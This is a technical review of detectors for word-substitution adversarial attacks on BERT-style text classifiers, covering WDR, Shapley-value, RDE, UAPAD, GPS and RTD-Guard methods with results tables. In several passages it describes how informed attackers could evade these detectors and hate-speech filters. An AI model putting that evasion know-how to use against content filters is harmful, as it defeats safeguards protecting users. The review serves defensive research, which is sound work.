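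A site could run the masked copies in parallel to get a faster answer, but the total computation would be the same. Training the detector also requires queries. Scoring 3,000 reviews of 215 words takes about 645,000, in addition to those the attack needs to produce 1,500 adversarial texts. A site can avoid these queries by using a detector that is already trained, provided it transfers well to the site's own texts.

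Mosca and colleagues did not design WDR for attacks that misspell words, but they expected the idea to work against them to some extent, because a misspelled word must also have a large effect on the label. Zhang and colleagues later measured accuracies between 79.9% and 95.0% against two attacks that alter letters inside words.

A more serious gap is that none of these attacks takes the detector into account. An attacker who knows about WDR could look for a rewording that spreads its effect over many words, so that masking any one of them changes little. Mosca and colleagues raise this possibility but leave testing it to future work. They also name hate speech as an application that still needs testing.

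### Dividing the prediction among the words

Masking one word at a time can miss substitutes that reinforce each other. *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) describes a related detector that instead measures the influence of words with Shapley values. These come from game theory and divide a payout among players according to what each contributed. Here the players are the words and the payout is the classifier's prediction.

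Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 50% for an empty text, 52% for "truly", 80% for "awful" and 90% for "truly awful". Adding "awful" raises the probability by 30 points if the text is empty and by 38 if it already contains "truly". The Shapley value of "awful" is the average of these two increases, 34 points. "Truly" adds 2 points to the empty text and 10 to "awful", so its value is 6. The two values add up to the full 40-point rise from 50% to 90%.

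A longer text requires a weighted average over every possible subset of the other words. The number of subsets doubles with each extra word, so Huber and colleagues use an approximation called DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP works backwards through the layers of a neural network, so it needs white-box access to the classifier, while WDR needs only the classifier's outputs.

The detector passes the Shapley values of the first 100 words for every label to a small trained classifier, as WDR does with its scores. Against PWWS, the best F1 scores were 96% on IMDb, 94% on Yelp reviews, 91% on AG News and 77% on SST-2, so short texts were again the hardest. The Yelp result comes from a dataset of only 940 texts, including those used for training. Huber and colleagues tested only PWWS, and none of their text classifiers was built on BERT or a similar model.

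This detector transfers much less well than WDR. When Huber and colleagues trained it on SST-2 and tested it on IMDb, F1 was 42%, and 56% when they swapped the datasets. Training on Yelp gave 71% on IMDb and 66% on SST-2. WDR trained on news items had an F1 of 91.4% on IMDb. The difference may be partly because Huber and colleagues keep the Shapley values in the order of the words, so a detector trained on one kind of text may depend on where influential words usually occur in it.

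## Reading the classifier's internal values: RDE, UAPAD and GPS

WDR uses only the classifier's outputs, so it needs one query per word. A website that runs its own classifier can also read the classifier's internal values. Three detectors use this white-box access. RDE checks whether those values resemble the ones for ordinary texts, UAPAD changes them slightly and checks whether the label changes, and GPS masks selected words and measures how much the values change.

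### How a classifier turns a text into a vector

A classifier built on BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, which is a vector (a list) of 768 numbers. Each of twelve layers then adjusts every token's vector according to the other tokens, so "sick" ends up with different numbers in "a sick joke" and "a sick child". The classifier condenses these vectors into a single vector for the whole text. A final layer computes each label's logit by multiplying the numbers in that vector by fixed weights and adding up the products.

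Texts with similar vectors get similar logits. Training tends to cluster the vectors of texts with the same label, so negative film reviews form one cluster and positive reviews another, with the decision boundary between them. A successful attack has to move a text's vector across that boundary, and may leave it where few ordinary texts lie.

### RDE: measuring how unusual a vector is

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, look for such misplaced vectors with a method called robust density estimation (RDE). They run the classifier on its own training texts, collect the vectors just before the last layer, and fit a Gaussian to the vectors of each label. This is the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. It has a centre, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. The density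 at a vector z is proportional to

exp(−d²/2), where d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The quantity d is the distance from the centre relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A text 2 units from the centre along the first direction has d² = (2/2)² = 1, and its density is 61% of the density at the centre. A text equally far away along the second direction has d² = (2/0.5)² = 16, and its density is only 0.03% of the central value, so only this second text is unusual.

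RDE computes a text's density under the Gaussian for the label the classifier gave it. If a hate speech filter labelled a disguised insult harmless, RDE would compare the insult with harmless posts. It flags a text if the density is below a threshold, which Yoo and colleagues set so that 10% of clean texts were flagged. Fitting the Gaussians requires no adversarial texts, and scoring a new text requires no extra query because the classifier's normal run already produces the vector.

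### Two corrections to the Gaussian

Fitting a Gaussian directly to the 768-number vectors works badly. In some directions, the training vectors have a variance of only about 10⁻¹². The distance formula divides by these variances, so a tiny error in the estimated centre can produce a very large distance. A few odd training texts can also pull the estimated centre away from the main cluster.

RDE uses kernel PCA to deal with the directions in which the vectors hardly vary. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors differ most and describes each vector only by its position along them. Kernel PCA does this after a non-linear transformation, which lets it follow curved patterns. It needs only a similarity score for each pair of vectors, so it never computes the transformation itself. RDE uses a score that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards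 zero with distance, and it keeps 100 dimensions. Following curved patterns seems to help, since kernel PCA raised the detection rate from 77.9% with ordinary PCA to 86.9% for PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for IMDb reviews.

To handle the odd training texts, RDE uses the Minimum Covariance Determinant, which searches for the subset of vectors whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. By default, the subset contains slightly more than half of the vectors. The determinant measures the volume of a cluster. For vectors with two independent components, it is the product of their variances, so a few outliers that raise one variance from 0.25 to 1 make it four times larger. The chosen subset is therefore compact, and RDE calculates the centre and spread from it alone.

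With both corrections, RDE caught 97.9% of the adversarial texts in TextFooler attacks on a BERT classifier for Yelp restaurant reviews, while the plain Gaussian caught 41.3%.

### The benchmark of four attacks

Making 5,000 adversarial IMDb reviews took up to 44 hours, so Yoo and colleagues published their adversarial texts for other researchers to use. The collection covers four attacks (PWWS, BAE, TextFooler and a stricter version of TextFooler), four datasets and four classifiers. They tested RDE only on the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, which leaves 32 combinations. They excluded two of these because the stricter TextFooler seldom changed the classifier's label for an SST-2 passage.

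These are RDE's detection rates with BERT classifiers, at a false alarm rate of 10%:

| Dataset | Median length | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Stricter TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 161 words | 96.6% | 87.8% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| Yelp | 152 words | 97.9% | 92.7% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| AG News | 44 words | 95.8% | 88.7% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| SST-2 | 16 words | 66.1% | 54.3% | 48.0% | – |

On the three datasets with longer texts, RDE caught more than 93% of the BAE texts, while FGWS caught less than 65%. This is expected, since RDE ignores how common a word is. FGWS had a higher detection rate than RDE in only five of the 30 combinations, all with PWWS.

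Yoo and colleagues also report the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial text a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations. Besides FGWS and the plain Gaussian, the comparison included a detector that uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how improbable a text is.

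SST-2 is the clear exception in the table. RDE missed about half of the BAE texts there, and it caught 54.3% of the PWWS texts while FGWS caught 79.9%. The researchers suggest this is because the passages are very short.

### Failed attacks and informed attackers

The main tests left out every attack that failed to change the label. When Yoo and colleagues added these failed attacks as texts that RDE should flag, its AUC fell sharply for BAE and for the stricter TextFooler, which succeeded in only 11% of its attempts on IMDb. Some of the failed texts are almost identical to the originals, so whether missing them is an error is debatable and depends on how one defines "attacked".

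The mix of texts also affected the scores. When about one text in ten was adversarial, RDE still caught 98.8% of the stricter TextFooler reviews, but its F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7%, which implies that about four in ten of its flags were wrong.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows how RDE works. This attacker keeps replacing words after the label has changed, until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label, which moves the vector closer to ordinary texts with that label. For TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa, this lowered RDE's AUC from 98.6% to 92.9%, but the attack needed 786 queries per text instead of 625. FGWS did slightly better against these texts, presumably because they contain more substitutes. An even stronger version of the attack evaded RDE, but its texts had more grammatical errors and were further from the original meaning.

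*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) replaces the Gaussian with halfspace-mass depth, another measure of how close a vector is to the core of the training data. Halfspace-mass depth does not assume that the vectors follow a bell curve. It also has no gradient, so an attacker with white-box access cannot use gradients to find a rewording that evades it, but could still search by trial and error.

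### UAPAD: one fixed disturbance for every text

RDE needs the classifier's training data, which a company may not have if it obtained only the finished classifier. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) propose UAPAD, a detector for this situation, in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*. UAPAD relies on a universal adversarial perturbation, a single set of numbers that changes a classifier's label for most inputs when added to their embeddings. The perturbation does not correspond to any words, so nobody could type it into a post.

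Computing the perturbation, δ, takes four steps:

1. Take texts from an unrelated dataset. Gao and colleagues used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference.
2. Adjust the embeddings of these texts until the classifier assigns a label with more than 85% confidence, and discard those that do not reach this level. The texts need not make sense as film reviews or news items, because they only have to produce confident answers.
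3. Start from a random δ, add it to all of them, and use the classifier's gradients to change δ in whatever direction most increases the classifier's total error. The classifier itself stays unchanged.
4. After each change, rescale δ to a fixed length, and stop when it pushes most of the predictions to one particular label.

To check a text with embeddings x, UAPAD runs the classifier on x and on x + wδ, where the weight w sets the strength of the disturbance δ. It flags the text if the two labels differ. Gao and colleagues used w = 0.5 throughout.

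UAPAD assumes that most attacks stop once the label flips, which leaves the text just across the decision boundary. The reworded insult in the first section had logits of 1.3 for "harmless" and 0.9 for "hateful", a gap of 0.4. If the disturbance shifts the gap by 1.0 towards "hateful", the label flips and UAPAD flags the text. The same shift doesn't flip the label of an ordinary post that the classifier labels "harmless" with 95% confidence, because its gap is 2.9. But a harmless post with 70% confidence has a gap of 0.85, so it would cause a false alarm.

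Two queries are enough because UAPAD does all its searching in advance and then tests only whether the label stays the same under one perturbation of known strength. The two queries can also run in parallel. In a timing test by Gao and colleagues, UAPAD took 3.58 seconds to process 1,500 SST-2 passages, compared with 3.42 seconds for the classifier alone, although the computation roughly doubles.

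The fourth step raises a difficulty. If δ pushes every text towards "harmless", it cannot flip the label of a text already labelled "harmless". A detector behind a hate speech filter receives only such texts, so a site would need a perturbation that pushes towards "hateful". Gao and colleagues report that only about 3% of texts keep their label under the perturbation. This is hard to reconcile with a push towards a single label, since many test texts would already have that label.

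### How accurate UAPAD is

Gao and colleagues tested UAPAD on BERT classifiers for SST-2, IMDb and AG News, using texts altered by TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. Its accuracy ranged from 81.2% to 95.8% on successful attacks, and from 77.5% to 92.0% when the test also included failed ones. It ranked first or tied for first in accuracy among five detectors in 15 of 18 comparisons. Its best results were on AG News.

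Some of these figures need caution. On IMDb, the researchers report an accuracy of 84.1% and an F1 of 72.6% against TextFooler, on what they describe as a balanced set. These figures cannot both be right, because an accuracy of 84.1% on a balanced set implies an F1 of at least 81%, even if every error is a missed attack. RDE also did worse on IMDb here than in its own paper. Its accuracy against TextFooler was 83.2%, whereas the detection rate in its own paper implies about 93%.

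Rusert tested UAPAD again in 2025 on PWWS attacks, with three classifiers per dataset:

| Dataset | UAPAD accuracy | Weights | False alarm rate on unmodified texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.8–94.1% | 0.2–1.6 | 9.6–14.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 78.8–81.1% | 0.2–1.2 | 16.8–31.3% |
| IMDb | 70.0–77.0% | 0.3–1.9 | 12.6–30.5% |
| SST-2 | 69.4–83.1% | 0.2–1.3 | 15.8–43.0% |

UAPAD was more accurate than WDR in eight of these 12 combinations, including all six with short reviews. It did worst on IMDb, which has the longest texts. Gao and colleagues saw a smaller drop there and suggested that attacked texts differ more from the originals when the reviews are long.

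The need to choose a weight weakens the claim that UAPAD needs no data. Rusert chose the weight that gave the highest accuracy for each classifier, and these weights differ by a factor of almost ten. The RoBERTa classifiers always needed the highest weights. A site could find the right weight only by testing UAPAD on adversarial texts. Without them, UAPAD's accuracy would probably be lower than in the table.

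The false alarm rates come from a separate test and do not fully agree with the accuracy figures. For the SST-2 classifier built on ALBERT, UAPAD was 81.9% accurate on a balanced set, so its false alarm rate there could be at most 36.2%. In the separate test, it flagged 43.0% of unmodified texts.

### GPS: how far each word moves the vector

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026), the newest of the three detectors, returns to masking single words, as WDR does, but it masks fewer of them and measures the effect on the vector instead of the logits. Like UAPAD, it is based on the idea that adversarial texts lie near the decision boundary, where small changes have large effects. Tuck and Verma expected this instability to show in the vector as well as in the label.

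GPS handles each text in five steps:

1. It runs the classifier and averages the final vectors of all the tokens. The result, e(T), represents the text T.
2. It ranks the words by gradient. The classifier's loss is −ln(confidence), and the gradient measures how fast this loss would change if the numbers in a token's embedding changed slightly. The length of the gradient vector is the token's score, and a word's score is the sum over its tokens.
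3. It masks the 20 highest-ranked words one at a time. With word k masked, the classifier produces a new average vector, ẽ_k.
4. For each of these words, it computes the sensitivity s_k, the cosine distance between the two vectors.
5. It lists the sensitivities and gradient scores in the order of the words, with zeros for all words outside the top 20, and passes this sequence to a small trained network that decides whether to flag the text.

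The formula in the fourth step is

s_k = 1 − (e(T) · ẽ_k) / (‖e(T)‖ ‖ẽ_k‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so s_k is zero if masking the word leaves the direction unchanged. If the original vector were (3, 4) and the masked one (4, 3), the top of the fraction would be 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and the bottom 5 × 5 = 25, so s_k would be 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. In the experiments, s_k averaged 0.014 for clean texts and 0.028 for adversarial texts, or angles of about 10 and 14 degrees.

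The network is a BiLSTM, which reads a sequence in both directions and so can use the positions of the sensitive words. It is tiny by current standards, with about 257,000 parameters, but training it requires both clean and adversarial texts.

Zhu and colleagues point out a possible flaw in ranking words by gradient. An attacker chooses words that matter for the correct label, while a defender can only measure which words matter for the wrong one. In practice the ranking worked fairly well. For a RoBERTa classifier on Yelp reviews, the top 20 words included more than 80% of the altered ones when an attack changed six words or fewer. A typical Yelp review has about 150 words, so a random choice of 20 would find roughly 13%.

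### Results against three attacks

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDb, Yelp and AG News, with classifiers built on RoBERTa and its larger relative DeBERTa. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which alters letters inside words. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, they generated a balanced set of 5,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing, and they discarded attacks that failed to change the label.

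They compared GPS with two other white-box detectors. TextShield passes several gradient-based measures of word importance to four small networks. Its code was not available, so they rebuilt it from the published description. The other detector, Sharp, searches for a small change to the input that increases the classifier's loss as much as possible, and it treats a steep increase as a sign of an attack. This table gives the accuracy of GPS, with the better of the two rivals in brackets:

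| Dataset | Classifier | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | RoBERTa | 84.5% (84.6%) | 88.7% (89.3%) | 89.5% (88.3%) |
| AG News | DeBERTa | 83.9% (84.0%) | 88.4% (88.3%) | 89.7% (87.8%) |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 84.5% (87.3%) | 91.9% (88.8%) | 95.8% (85.9%) |
| IMDb | DeBERTa | 75.5% (79.7%) | 85.9% (80.0%) | 96.8% (77.5%) |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 83.6% (91.0%) | 89.9% (91.2%) | 92.7% (89.5%) |
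| Yelp | DeBERTa | 87.0% (90.5%) | 91.7% (91.7%) | 93.1% (90.2%) |

According to the paper's abstract, GPS is over 85% accurate across these datasets, attacks and classifiers. Its average accuracy is 88.5%, but five of the 18 results are below 85%. All five involve BERT-Attack, and the lowest is 75.5%, for the DeBERTa classifier on IMDb. In each of the six BERT-Attack tests, at least one rival was more accurate than GPS. GPS has its clearest advantage against DeepWordBug, whose misspellings a spell checker could often catch.

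An accuracy of 88.7% on a balanced set, as for TextFooler on AG News with RoBERTa, would be compatible with any false alarm rate up to 22.6%. The extended version, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), breaks down the errors for a variant that averages gradients over many intermediate versions of the embeddings. With 100 such versions, the variant caught 92.0% of the adversarial texts in this setting with a precision of 77.2%, so it must have flagged about 27% of the clean news items. Standard GPS was more accurate, so its errors may be divided differently between missed attacks and false alarms.

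### Is it the altered words or the whole text?

Tuck and Verma argue that altered words are unusually sensitive compared with words that are important in an ordinary text. Their averages suggest that other words in an adversarial text are more sensitive too. The average sensitivity of adversarial texts was 1.93 times that of clean texts when GPS used gradients to choose which words to mask, and 1.88 times when it masked 20 random words.

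If only the altered words were unstable, random masking should show a much smaller difference, at least in long texts. In an earlier test, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in IMDb reviews. At that rate, a random choice of 20 words would include one or two altered ones. To raise the average by a factor of 1.88, those words would have to be about 15 times as sensitive as the rest. It is more likely that masking almost any word moves the vector of an adversarial text further than usual. (On AG News, 20 words are nearly half the text, so even a random choice would include many of the altered ones.)

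Choosing words by gradient still produced a better detector than choosing them at random. Average accuracy was 83.2% with gradients and 71.0% with random words against BERT-Attack, and 89.4% and 78.3% against TextFooler. One explanation is that gradients find the altered words, which carry extra information. Tuck and Verma tested this by comparing how well each ranking method found the altered words with how accurate the resulting detector was. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the results in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp. On IMDb it was 0.26, too weak to distinguish from chance.

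The gradient scores could also help by giving the network information about the classifier's confidence. With random selection, the network receives an importance score of 1 for every chosen word, while with gradient selection it receives the actual scores. In a classifier with two labels, every gradient in a text is proportional to 1 − confidence, so all else being equal, the scores are 40 times larger at 60% confidence than at 99%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the network learning that adversarial texts have low confidence. A version that masked random words but kept the gradient scores could settle this.

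The difference affects how much a moderator can learn from a flag. If the altered words stand out, GPS could highlight them, and the moderator could judge whether each looks like a substitute. If the whole text is unstable, the flag may be correct even though the highlighted words are ordinary.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Because the BiLSTM learns from adversarial texts, it could learn the habits of a particular attack. Tuck and Verma trained GPS on each attack separately, using IMDb and Yelp reviews, and tested it on the others. These are the F1 scores:

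| Trained on | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack | Tested on DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90.4% | 83.9% | 91.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 87.5% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 87.5% | 64.9% | 94.3% |

A detector trained on TextFooler did almost as well against BERT-Attack as one trained on BERT-Attack itself. The exception is the detector trained on DeepWordBug, whose F1 fell from 94.3% to 64.9% against BERT-Attack, which is worse than flagging every text. Tuck and Verma explain that training on a weak attack does not prepare a detector for a stronger one. TextShield's F1 fell less in the same test, from 83.1% to 72.9%. Sharp, which uses a fixed threshold and has no network to train, stayed at about 84%.

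GPS also worked well on datasets it wasn't trained on. Its F1 was 87.8% on IMDb after training on Yelp and 85.5% in the other direction, while Sharp scored about 76% in both cases. Moving a detector trained on RoBERTa's vectors to a DeBERTa classifier lowered its F1 from 88.6% to 82.7%. A site could therefore train GPS on published word substitution attacks and expect it to catch similar ones, but its results on misspellings would be a poor guide to how well it detects fluent substitutes.

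With 20 masked words, GPS needs about a tenth of the queries that WDR needs for an average IMDb review, plus one computation of the gradients. Masking five words gave at least 98% of the performance of masking 50. The need for white-box access is harder to reduce. Tuck and Verma suggest that a site without it could compute the gradients on a substitute model, but GPS would still need the classifier's internal vectors to measure the sensitivities, and a service that returns only labels and probabilities does not provide them.

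## Finding replaced words with a separate language model: RTD-Guard

A substituted word often fits its sentence badly, and a language model can measure this without information from the classifier. RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a language model trained to tell original words from replaced ones. RTD-Guard masks the words that look most like replacements, then runs the classifier again to check whether the label depended on them.

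### DISP: two BERT models that repair a text

In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues had already trained language models to find altered words. Their method, DISP, aimed to repair texts so that an unchanged classifier would label them correctly. One BERT model classifies each token as altered or unaltered. A second BERT model receives a blank in place of each suspicious token, with two tokens of context on either side, and predicts the missing word's vector. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is closest to the prediction.

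Mozes and colleagues applied DISP to the comedy review that PWWS had changed to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". DISP replaced "a impertinent" with "the little" and left "odoriferous" alone, which was enough to return the classifier to "positive" with 79.3% confidence. Repairs can also go wrong. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, DISP replaced a misspelled "disappointment" with "that", which removed the only word of criticism in the sentence.

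The first BERT model has to learn from altered texts. Zhou and colleagues produced these by misspelling words and by replacing them with random words or with words that have similar vectors. This last kind of change was the hardest to detect. On SST-2, DISP found 55% of these replacements, and 48% of the words it marked had been altered. On IMDb, both figures were about 20%.

Even so, DISP raised the classifier's accuracy on these IMDb reviews from 86.2% to 93.5%, compared with 94.3% on unmodified reviews. Surprisingly, it recovered nine tenths of the lost accuracy by finding a fifth of the altered words. Its unnecessary replacements elsewhere in the review may also have disrupted the attack.

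DISP was a weaker detector than FGWS in most of the tests by Mozes and colleagues. On IMDb, it caught 66.2% of the texts altered by PWWS with a false alarm rate of 9.4%, while FGWS caught 76.4% with almost the same false alarm rate. Unlike FGWS, DISP also covers misspellings.

### Replaced token detection

RTD-Guard avoids training on attacks by using an existing model, ELECTRA. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced ELECTRA as a way to teach a language model English with less compute. BERT learns by filling in blanks, so it learns only from the roughly 15% of tokens that are blanked out. ELECTRA's training task, replaced token detection, lets it learn from every token.

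The training uses two models. A small generator fills in the blanks, and a larger discriminator reads the result and decides for each token whether it is the original. If the generator happens to guess the original word, that token counts as original. For token t of text x, the discriminator computes

D(x, t) = sigmoid(wᵀh_t),

where h_t is the token's vector, w is a list of learned weights, and the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−u), turns any number u into a probability. D is the probability that the token is original. The loss is −ln D for an original token and −ln(1 − D) for a replaced one. If the discriminator gives a replaced token a 90% chance of being original, the loss is 2.30, and if it gives 10%, the loss is only 0.11.

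Like the generator, a word substitution attack replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, so Zhu and colleagues expected the discriminator to detect those replacements too. But the generator replaces words at random positions, while an attacker picks the words that matter most to the classifier. The generator is also not trained to preserve meaning, whereas PWWS and TextFooler look for synonyms. BAE is the attack most similar to the generator, since it also gets its replacements from a model that fills in blanks.

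### The four steps of RTD-Guard

For a text x and a classifier f, RTD-Guard works as follows:

1. It runs the discriminator once and gives each token i a replacement probability, p_i. In the notation above, p_i = 1 − D(x, i).
2. It masks the k tokens with the highest p_i. The result is x^m. Zhu and colleagues set k to 5.
3. It runs the classifier on x and on x^m. If c is the label that the classifier gave to x, the score is S = (f(x)_c − f(x^m)_c)², the squared change in confidence in that label.
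4. It flags the text if S > τ. The default threshold τ is 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 30 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues chose the square because it amplifies large changes, but the amplification doesn't affect which texts are flagged, since S exceeds 0.09 exactly when the size of the change exceeds 0.3. Squaring does remove the direction of the change. If masking a few odd tokens raised the classifier's confidence from 60% to 95%, S would be 0.1225 and RTD-Guard would flag the text, even though masking the substituted words in an attacked text should lower confidence.

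Here is an example with invented numbers and k = 2. A hate speech filter labels the post "You are a heinous human and nobody here can stand you" as harmless, with 60% confidence. The discriminator gives "heinous" a replacement probability of 0.8, "human" 0.6 and every other word less than 0.1. RTD-Guard masks "heinous" and "human". The rest of the post is still hostile, and the filter's confidence in "harmless" falls to 22%. The score is (0.60 − 0.22)² = 0.144, so RTD-Guard flags the post.

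If the post were only "You are a heinous human", masking the same two words would leave "You are a", which contains no insult. The filter might then label the post harmless with 65% confidence. The score would be 0.0025, and the method would not flag the post. So the method works only if the remaining words contain evidence for the right label. With k = 5, it would mask all five words of this post.

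The paper demonstrates the method on an attacked news item about an email scam against a police force. Before the attack, the classifier labelled the item "science and technology" with 97% confidence. The attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label became "world" with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and the first part of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" earlier in the text. The classifier then returned to "science and technology" with 96% confidence. This left at most 4% for "world", so the score was at least 0.25.

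RTD-Guard can restore the original label even when its discriminator misses some of the substitutes. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, an attack replaced about eleven words, including "medal", which became "decorating", and the label changed from "sports" to "science and technology". RTD-Guard masked only five of the substitutes, and the label returned to "sports".

### Perplexity, a simpler use of a language model

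A simpler way to use a language model is to measure how improbable the whole text is. The usual measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a model such as GPT-2 gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. A detector can flag every text whose perplexity is above a threshold, without running the classifier at all.

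Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, which can hide a change to one of them. Suppose a substitution only lowers one token's probability, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. This raises perplexity by 11% in a text of 44 tokens, but by only 3% in a text of 150. Ordinary texts probably differ from each other by much more than that. Yoo and colleagues found that attacked texts do have higher perplexity on average, but judged it inadequate as a detector. RTD-Guard scores each token separately, so the score of one odd word is not averaged with the rest of the text.

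### Detection rates

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on the adversarial texts that Yoo and colleagues had published, using BERT classifiers for AG News, IMDb and Yelp. They compared it with six other detectors. These are the detection rates for the four strongest, and for perplexity, at a false alarm rate of 10%:

| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | RDE | GradMask | WDR | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
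| AG News | TextFooler | 69.5% | 95.8% | 95.4% | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| AG News | PWWS | 66.2% | 89.7% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| AG News | BAE | 23.0% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 91.4% | 98.1% |
| AG News | Stricter TextFooler | 31.4% | 92.2% | 99.0% | 94.1% | 100% |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 43.9% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 33.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 92.5% | 98.1% |
| IMDb | BAE | 23.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 98.0% |
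| IMDb | Stricter TextFooler | 24.6% | 98.7% | 96.2% | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 39.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Yelp | PWWS | 37.6% | 83.8% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 97.6% |
| Yelp | BAE | 17.8% | 90.4% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| Yelp | Stricter TextFooler | 13.9% | 92.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RTD-Guard had or tied for the highest detection rate in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the stricter TextFooler on IMDb, where RDE and WDR did better. RTD-Guard's lead was often small, but on BAE texts from AG News it missed 1.9%, while WDR, the next best, missed 8.6%. This is consistent with BAE's similarity to ELECTRA's generator. Perplexity did worst against the attacks with the most fluent substitutes. Its detection rate of 13.9% on Yelp was hardly better than the 10% it would get by flagging texts at random.

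RDE scored lower here than in its own paper on several of the same attacks, for example 89.6% instead of 96.6% for BAE on AG News. On AG News and IMDb, using the original figures would narrow RTD-Guard's lead, but it would still come first.

The paper also reports F1 scores, but these seem to come from other thresholds. RTD-Guard's F1 against the stricter TextFooler on Yelp is 97.1%, above the maximum of 95.2% possible on a balanced set with a 10% false alarm rate. The detection rates are therefore safer to compare.

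The choice of test texts favours RTD-Guard in one respect, because Zhu and colleagues left out SST-2, a set of short film reviews in the collection by Yoo and colleagues. Its passages have a median length of 16 words. Short film reviews were the hardest texts for WDR and RDE, and they could be hard for RTD-Guard too, since five masked tokens would be almost a third of a typical passage.

BERT was also the only kind of classifier in these tests. Zhang and colleagues tested GradMask, which also looks for a change in confidence after masking, with several kinds of classifier. Against PWWS and TextFooler, its accuracy was 90.5% to 96.8% with BERT and ALBERT, but 75.0% to 82.8% with two older kinds of neural network. They explain that the older networks give more moderate confidences, which change less after masking. RTD-Guard might have the same problem, especially with a fixed threshold of 30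 points.

### Speed and the choice of model

RTD-Guard needs one extra query per text, plus one run of the discriminator. It took 35.3 seconds for 2,444 news items, compared with 63.9 for RDE, 123.1 for perplexity and 168.3 for GradMask. This is four times the 8.9 seconds that the classifier needs alone, though Zhu and colleagues describe the increase as marginal. The total is still only about 14 milliseconds per item. The comparison omits UAPAD, which needs no second model and may well be faster.

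The discriminator, the largest ELECTRA model with 335 million parameters, takes about half of the 35.3 seconds. The smallest model, with 14 million, reduces the total to 28.8 seconds, but it caught only 90.9% of the BAE texts on AG News, compared with 98.1% for the largest. The middle size, with 110 million, was within three points of the largest in all 12 combinations and slightly better in four, so it is not clear that the largest model is worth the extra computation.

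How suspicious tokens were removed made little difference. Zhu and colleagues tried deleting them, replacing them with a marker for unknown words, and having ELECTRA's generator fill the gaps. On AG News, every variant caught at least 95.2% of the adversarial texts from each attack. They conclude that detection depends mainly on finding the right tokens.

### Does the wrong label mislead the defender?

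Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using a separate model. An attacker ranks words by their importance to the correct label, but a defender sees only the wrong label that the classifier gives the attacked text, and has to rank words by their importance to that. They call this mismatch label shift and argue that it severely weakens detectors that rely on such rankings. The discriminator avoids the problem because it never uses the classifier's label.

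The mismatch cannot change the ranking when there are only two labels. The two probabilities add up to one, so if masking a word lowers the probability of "harmless" by 20 points, it raises the probability of "hateful" by 20 points. Ranking a text's words by the size of their effect therefore gives the same order for either label, and so does ranking them by gradient. Two of the three datasets in the paper have two labels. The third has four news topics, so the rankings can differ.

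The experiments also suggest that the wrong label is good enough for finding altered words. GPS found most of them by gradient, and Zhang and colleagues used the predicted label to rank words usefully in their detector, GradMLMD. It masks a word, has a language model suggest three words for the gap, and checks how often the classifier's label changes. The original version did this for every word. GradMLMD does it only for the 30% with the largest gradients, and F1 fell by more than half a point in only five of 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack.

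Zhang and colleagues also compared the words that GradMLMD skips with those that a full search had shown to be unimportant. On average, 86% of the skipped words were unimportant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the full search found at least 70% of all words unimportant, so skipping words at random would also have scored at least 70%.

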